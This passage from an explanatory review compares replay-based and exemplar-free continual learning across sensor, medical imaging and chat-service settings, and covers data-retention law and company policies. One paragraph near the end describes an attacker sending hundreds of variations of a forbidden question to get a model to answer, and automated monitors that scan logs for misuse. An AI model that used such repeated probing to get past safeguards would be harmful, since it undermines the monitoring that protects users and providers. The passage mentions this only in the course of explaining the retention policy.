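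Replay may also be more robust to unusual tasks. On Li and colleagues' five datasets, RanPAC scored 87.1% when each dataset was one task, but 58.0% when tasks mixed the datasets. Li and colleagues suggest that RanPAC's features can't separate such varied classes. This seems unlikely to fully explain the drop, because an analytic classifier with fixed features gives the same result however its examples are grouped into tasks. RanPAC also fine-tunes the network on the first task, so the mix of classes in that task may matter more.

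### New people instead of new classes

Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition*, studied a model that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from wearable sensor data. Each task introduced a new person but kept the same activities, a setup called domain-incremental learning, so the model did not have to separate old classes from new ones.

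Their exemplar-free method freezes a network pretrained on phone data from 51 other people, but keeps training the output layer. It also adds small trainable gates, which multiply each feature channel by a number between 0 and 1. A gate can turn a channel down for someone who moves more forcefully, but it can't create new features. The replay method, DER++, trains the whole network and stores 500 short windows of sensor data. The figures are final accuracies in percent, averaged over ten orderings of the people.

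| Dataset | People | New data only | Frozen network with gates | Replay, 500 windows | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAMAP2 | 8 | 56.7 | 77.7 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| DSA | 8 | 68.7 | 78.7 | 94.1 | 97.4 |
| UCI-HAR | 30 | 75.6 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 94.1 |
| RealWorld | 15 | 51.4 | 65.6 | 77.1 | 79.9 |

Storing no data lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 points. On PAMAP2, the exemplar-free model was nearly as accurate as the replay model just after training on each new person (93.8% versus 95.4%). The gap came mainly from forgetting, which was 16.2 points without stored data and 6.3 with it. The gates added little, since a frozen network with only a trainable output layer already scored 76.5%.

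Azghan and colleagues also gave the gated model a buffer of 500 windows, which raised its accuracy on PAMAP2 to 84.3%. Training the whole network with a buffer of the same size added the remaining 5.8 points. Without a buffer, training the whole network gave the worst result in the table. The stored data thus helped the model retain what it had learned from earlier people and made it safe to keep adapting the network.

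The exemplar-free method has practical advantages on a watch. It updates 2.5% of the weights, and each training step takes 60% as long. It also avoids storing raw movement data, which can reveal a person's health and daily routine. But the replay method needed only 500 two-second windows, at most 17 minutes of movement, for its 12-point lead on PAMAP2.

The quality of the pretraining probably explains much of the difference between this result and the success of frozen image networks, since a network gains far less general knowledge from the data of 51 people than from 14 million images.

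### What exemplar-free methods keep

Exemplar-free methods store no examples, but they usually store something else. The method in *When Prompt-based Incremental Learning Does Not Meet Strong Pretraining* (2023), for instance, keeps no images but keeps feature statistics for every old class. Researchers also disagree about what counts as replay. Li and colleagues list RAPF, a method based on CLIP, with an empty buffer, while *Mind the Gap* counts it as a replay method.

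These items can take more memory than the images they replace. The table compares some of them with uncompressed CIFAR-100 images, which take 3,072 bytes each. The figures are for 100 classes, 768 features and four bytes per number unless stated otherwise.

| What the learner keeps | Size | Images that would fit in the same space |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | 0.3 MB | 100 |
| A copy of a ResNet-32 | 1.9 MB | 603 |
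| The matrix $G$ for an analytic classifier | 2.4 MB | 768 |
| A copy of a ResNet-18 | 47 MB | 15,200 |
| A covariance matrix for every class | 236 MB | 76,800 |
| The matrix $G$ with 10,000 features | 400 MB | 130,000 |

All of CIFAR-100's training images would take 154 MB, less than either of the last two items. The last row reflects RanPAC's usual form, which expands the network's features to 10,000 random combinations. Even if only half of each symmetric matrix were stored, $G$ would still be larger than the dataset.

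Experiments on small images exaggerate how much space class means and model copies take compared with stored images. An uncompressed photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes as much space as 49 class means, and a copy of a ResNet-18 takes only as much as about 310 such photographs.

Storage comparisons can easily leave out what these methods keep. Azghan and colleagues list 10.3 MB for replay on PAMAP2 and zero for EWC, noting that EWC stores other information. EWC has to keep the old value and the importance of each of the network's 7.44 million weights. At four bytes per number, that comes to about 60 MB, nearly six times the size of the replay buffer. EWC was also 24 points less accurate than replay.

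Li and colleagues convert everything a method stores into megabytes and compare methods at equal budgets. Class-incremental methods trained from scratch benefit greatly from more memory. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's accuracy rose from about 35% with 4 MB to over 90% with 100 MB, which is enough to hold roughly two thirds of the training images. Pretrained methods that store no past examples need less memory. RanPAC reached 90.6% on CIFAR-100 with 16 MB. On Tiny-ImageNet, increasing its memory from 16 to 439 MB raised its accuracy by only 1.2 points.

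This budget leaves out the network. The vision transformer that RanPAC uses has about 86 million weights, which take up 344 MB, more than twice as much as the whole CIFAR-100 training set. Leaving it out is reasonable if the device already uses the network for other purposes. Otherwise, its full size should count.

Storage size in megabytes also doesn't measure privacy, because a large pretrained network can contain nothing about a company's own users, while a small set of class means may reveal something about them.

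### Whether the "new" classes were new

A frozen network that already recognises cats, lorries and roses has little left to learn from CIFAR-100. *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022) tests Continual-CLIP, which is CLIP without any further training, and finds that it does well on several continual learning tests. The model can't forget because it never changes, but the paper acknowledges that CLIP may already have seen some of the test classes during pretraining.

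Researchers have mostly looked for duplicate images. *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) compared ImageNet-21K with ten common image datasets. None of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images appeared in ImageNet-21K, and the largest overlap with any test set was 25 of the 3,669 images in a set of pet photographs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports a median overlap of 2.2% between CLIP's training data and evaluation datasets, although one dataset had an overlap of 21.5%.

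The overlap between classes is much larger. According to *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025), Kim and colleagues removed every ImageNet class that was similar or identical to a class in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, a total of 389 out of 1,000. A network pretrained on ImageNet was therefore probably not trained on the test photographs, but it has already learned to recognise many of the things in them.

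Some attempts to rule out this problem avoid overlap in the images but not in the classes. *Singular Value Fine-tuning for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) cites good results on ImageNet-R as evidence that its gains don't come entirely from leaked data. But ImageNet-R's classes come from ImageNet, so it tests new styles rather than new classes. *PECTP* (2024) lists ImageNet-A among the benchmarks without overlap, although ImageNet-A's classes also come from ImageNet.

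Results with weaker pretraining give some idea of how much prior knowledge matters. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a network pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes without labels, instead of on the much larger ImageNet-21K with labels. The accuracy of plain class means on CIFAR-100 fell from 66.8% to 51.9%. Class means still beat replay, which scored 48.7% even though its buffer now held 500 images.

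The best evidence that exemplar-free methods can work on material less familiar to CLIP comes from VTAB, a varied collection of image tasks on which CLIP scored only 31.5% without further training. The exemplar-free method in *Mind the Gap* scored 1.9 points higher there than the best version of CLAP with replay.

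## Practice in hospitals and consumer services

The law usually requires hospitals to keep patients' records for years, although researchers often name hospitals as organisations that can't keep old data. Farquhar and Gal, for example, raise this possibility but cite no law that would prevent storage. It is harder to determine whether a hospital may train models on its stored records and whether it may send them elsewhere.

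### Keeping, reusing and moving medical records

In Germany, the Civil Code generally requires doctors and hospitals to keep a patient's file for ten years after treatment ends. In the United States, the federal health privacy rules (HIPAA) set no such period, but state laws generally do. Under the GDPR, a patient can't have a record erased while the law requires the hospital to keep it. The hospital's archive therefore often already holds the scans that a replay buffer would store.

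A hospital that is legally required to keep a scan still needs separate legal grounds to train a model on it. The GDPR requires a legal basis and one of Article 9's exceptions for health data, such as a law that allows research with safeguards. HIPAA lets a hospital use records for treatment and for running its own services. For research, it generally requires the patient's authorisation, a waiver from a review board, or the removal of most or all identifying details.

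The GDPR counts disclosure as a form of processing, so a hospital needs legal grounds to send scans to another hospital or to a company, and the recipient needs its own grounds to hold them. Whether old scans can be used to prevent forgetting therefore depends largely on who updates the model. A hospital that updates its own classifier already has the old scans and mainly needs permission to reuse them. A company that supplies one classifier to many hospitals may have to return or delete each hospital's scans when a project ends, so it may be unable to keep a buffer of them even though every original scan still exists.

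### Replay across scanners

A model that reads medical images can lose accuracy when a hospital buys a new scanner, because the same organ looks slightly different in the new scanner's images. Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues (2021) simulated this in *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging* by training a model to outline three parts of the heart in scans from four manufacturers' machines. The model first trained on 1,120 image slices from Siemens scanners, then on a stream of 4,298 slices that gradually changed from Siemens to GE, Philips and finally Canon.

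The method kept 128 real images in memory. Every new image went into the memory and replaced the stored image closest to it in style. To measure style, a fixed pretrained network computed feature maps $f_1, f_2, \dots$ for each image, and the method compared the inner products of every pair:

$$G_{ij}\propto\langle f_i,f_j\rangle$$

These products record which features occur together but not where, so they reflect texture and contrast more than anatomy. Once the memory has some Canon images, a new Canon image therefore tends to replace one of them, and images from older scanners stay in the memory. The method doesn't need labels showing which scanner produced each image.

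The table gives Dice scores after training. A Dice score is twice the area of overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of the two outlines' areas, so a perfect outline scores 1.

| Training | Siemens | GE | Philips | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scanner only | 0.797 | 0.763 | 0.792 | 0.763 |
| Stream, no memory | 0.781 | 0.726 | 0.789 | 0.848 |
| Stream, EWC | 0.786 | 0.738 | 0.792 | 0.850 |
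| Stream, random replacement | 0.786 | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.847 |
| Stream, dynamic memory | 0.802 | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.840 |
| All data at once | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.852 |

Without stored images, the model ended 2.1 points lower on Siemens scans and 3.6 points lower on GE scans than with the dynamic memory. These losses are real but not catastrophic. Only the look of the images changed, so this was a mild form of domain-incremental learning. The model that never saw a GE scan did as well on GE scans as the one with the dynamic memory, and only Canon scans clearly required updating the model.

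Random replacement was also a weak baseline. Each new image replaced a randomly chosen one in the memory, so an image had only a $(127/128)^{758}$ chance, or about 0.3%, of surviving the next 758 arrivals, the number of Canon images in the stream. Reservoir sampling would have kept older images roughly in proportion to their share of the stream, but Perkonigg and colleagues didn't test it on its own.

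They also trained a model to find lung nodules in CT scans from four sources, again with a memory of 128 images, this time from a stream of only 883. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding nodules without false alarms. On the first source, a model trained on that source alone scored 0.645, and a model trained on the stream without a memory scored 0.682. A version of the method that also balanced the memory between groups of similar-looking images scored 0.750. Training on the stream therefore improved the model on its oldest data even without a memory, and replay added to the gain.

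Perkonigg and colleagues list privacy and storage among the possible obstacles to using their method. They used research images that others had already collected, so they did not test whether a hospital would permit the method.

### Replay across hospitals

Forgetting was much worse in a more recent study of two hospitals. In *Stable-Drift*, Theofilou, Thota and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest CT scans, first on 1,230 patients at hospital 1 and then on 1,998 patients at hospital 2. About 60% of the patients at hospital 1 had COVID-19, compared with 10% at hospital 2.

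The replay buffer held 30,000 raw image slices from hospital 1, or 9% of its training set, and supplied about half of each training batch. One version of the method chose the slices at random, and a second chose those whose features would change most in an update without replay. To find them, the second version trained a copy of the network on hospital 2's data alone and measured the angle between each slice's feature vectors before and after that training. It then took the 30 most affected slices from each patient, starting with the patients whose scans were most affected overall.

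The figures are the percentage of test patients that two kinds of network, a Swin Transformer and a ResNet-50, classified correctly.

| Training | Swin, hospital 1 | Swin, hospital 2 | ResNet, hospital 1 | ResNet, hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 only | 94.24 | 88.17 | 93.17 | 88.66 |
| Update without replay | 51.80 | 95.31 | 71.58 | 69.87 |
| Random replay | 92.21 | 90.70 | 87.29 | 79.01 |
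| Selected replay | 92.45 | 93.75 | 88.13 | 89.29 |

Without stored images, the Swin network's accuracy at hospital 1 fell by 42 points, to below what it would have scored by diagnosing every patient there as positive. Replaying randomly chosen images recovered all but 2 points of the loss. Choosing the images carefully added another 0.24 points, equivalent to less than one of the 281 test patients. At hospital 2, careful selection beat random replay by 3 points.

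A network that classified every patient at hospital 2 as healthy would be 88.2% accurate, which gives a baseline for judging the accuracies there. The ResNet figures are also hard to interpret, because training on hospital 2's data seems to have made the network worse at diagnosing that hospital's patients, even though it classified 90.4% of the individual slices correctly.

A buffer that holds 9% of the slices, with 30 slices per patient, contains scans from about 1,000 of the 1,230 patients. Choosing the slices at random would include almost every patient, since the average patient has about 270 slices. The number of stored images can therefore be a poor guide to how many people a buffer exposes.

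The selection method also needs all of hospital 1's training scans after hospital 2's data has arrived, because it can't measure what the update would damage until then. A hospital that had already deleted its old training set couldn't use the method. Random selection doesn't need the full set at that point, and it prevented forgetting nearly as well. Training requires batches that mix images from both hospitals. Theofilou and colleagues ran all their experiments on one server, so they didn't have to settle whether one hospital's scans could leave the building.

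They compared replay only with no protection, so the 42-point gap does not measure how much performance is lost by using a good exemplar-free method instead of replay. In the wearable-sensor study, which was also domain-incremental, that loss was 10 to 15 points.

### Keeping scans inside the hospital

Some medical researchers regard even a small buffer as a problem. *Towards Modality-Agnostic Continual Domain-Incremental Brain Lesion Segmentation* (2026) describes a method that stores raw brain scans and warns that storing them may conflict with governance rules in clinics. It suggests generative replay as an alternative but notes that generating realistic three-dimensional scans takes a lot of computation and data.

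Generating a summary of a scan is easier than generating the scan itself. *Continual Learning for fMRI-Based Brain Disorder Diagnosis* (2026) uses matrices that record how strongly the activity of different brain regions is connected. A matrix for 200 regions has about 20,000 distinct numbers, while a three-dimensional scan can have millions. The method replays generated matrices in place of patients' records. The number drawn for each hospital depends on the model's current accuracy there and how much the model has forgotten, so a hospital whose patients the model is starting to misdiagnose can get a larger share of the replay. The generator could still leak patients' data.

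In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own patients and shares only changes to the model. Each hospital could therefore keep a buffer of past scans on its own servers without moving them, but it would still need permission to reuse them. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) cites a comparison by Quarta and colleagues, who found that replay and weight penalties can both maintain accuracy on medical images, but often need careful tuning and access to a buffer.

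### How long chat services keep conversations

Companies that run chat services set many of their own retention periods. Verwimp and colleagues point out that past data is usually available when a model is trained on the original server, and the large AI companies train on servers they control or rent. How they may use a user's conversations depends mainly on what they have promised and what that user has allowed.

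Under its August 2025 *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. It extended retention to five years for those who agreed and kept its existing 30-day period for those who didn't. The longer period covers only chats that a user starts or resumes after agreeing. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to choose.

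Anthropic has revised its privacy policy twice since then, in January and July 2026. The summaries in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* mention no change to the five-year period, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* still gave it in July 2026. According to that page, the stored data is de-identified, and the 30 days run from when a user deletes a chat, so an undeleted chat can stay in the user's history longer.

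OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, whether or not the user allows training. The table compares the two companies' rules for consumer accounts.

| Type of data | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Chats, if the user allows training | Up to 5 years in training systems, de-identified | Until the user deletes them |
| Chats, if the user refuses training | 30 days after deletion | Until the user deletes them |
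| Deleted chats | Gone from storage within 30 days | Scheduled for deletion within 30 days |
| Incognito or temporary chats | Not used to improve models | Not used to improve models; kept for up to 30 days |

The OpenAI entries come from the company's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its answers to questions about consumer data. Both companies make exceptions for legal and security reasons. Anthropic, for example, keeps chats for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as violating its rules, and keeps the scores from those systems for up to seven years. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company may also use flagged chats to train models for its safety team, even if the user has otherwise refused training.

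The companies' rules on deleted chats would affect what a replay buffer could keep. Anthropic promises not to train future models on deleted chats, so it would have to find and remove them from any buffer. OpenAI's 30-day rule doesn't cover chats that the company has already de-identified and separated from the user's account, so those copies could presumably stay in a buffer after the user deleted the originals. Neither company offers to remove a chat's influence from a finished model, and Anthropic says that the data remains in models it has already trained.

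These pages show what the companies allow themselves to keep, but not whether anyone replays the chats or whether replay prevents forgetting. Anthropic's stated reasons for the five-year period are model development and safety improvements, which could equally mean training each new model from scratch on a larger collection. To measure the benefit of replay, a company would have to update the same model with and without old chats and test both versions on older abilities. Locai published small trial runs of roughly this kind for Jupiter-N, but the companies behind the most widely used chat services rarely disclose such comparisons.

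A buffer of consumer chats would also represent only users who agreed to let their chats be used for training. If people who discuss their health or their employer's business refuse more often, the model would get less replay on those subjects, however many chats the company stored.

### Zero-retention contracts

Some business customers pay for a service that stores almost nothing. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines zero data retention as not storing a customer's prompts or the model's responses after the model has answered. Under such a contract, the provider would have no stored conversations from that customer to replay.

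Anthropic has to approve each customer, and the contracts cover only certain products, mainly its programming interface and the business version of its coding tool. The company still keeps the results of its automated safety checks, and it can store conversations where the law requires it or to combat misuse.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, which took effect on 9 June 2026, required conversations with the company's most capable models to be stored for 30 days for safety reasons, including those of zero-retention customers. The company argued that some attacks can be detected only by examining many requests together. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden question in the hope that the model will answer one.

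Anthropic soon changed this arrangement. On 1 September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), it announced a system that would keep the logs in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use two of the models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with zero retention. The public beta followed in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that automated monitors scan the logs for signs of misuse, but staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read them, and nobody may use them to train models or safety classifiers. The conversations are therefore still stored, at the customer's expense, but Anthropic can't replay them in training.

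### When a court required storage

For several months in 2025, OpenAI had to keep output logs that it would normally have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for using their articles in training, and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. A federal court ordered OpenAI in May to preserve and separate the logs, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, an account by the law firm Duane Morris. Days later, the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order.

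The order overrode the 30-day rule for the logs it covered. If a user in the United States deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI would normally have erased it by the end of July, but the order required the company to keep the output. As with medical records, having to keep the data did not mean the company was allowed to train on it. OpenAI said the order did not change its training policies, so consumers could still opt out of training and the company still didn't train on business customers' data by default.

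OpenAI and the publishers later agreed to end the ongoing duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI could then resume deleting new logs on its usual schedule, except those from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. It had to keep the logs it had already set aside, apart from those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The agreement gives no reason for excluding these places, but all of them have data protection laws that limit storage.

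As the litigation continued, a judge ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to hand over 88 million output logs that predate its filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A company that keeps old conversations for training may therefore have to give them to its opponents in court.
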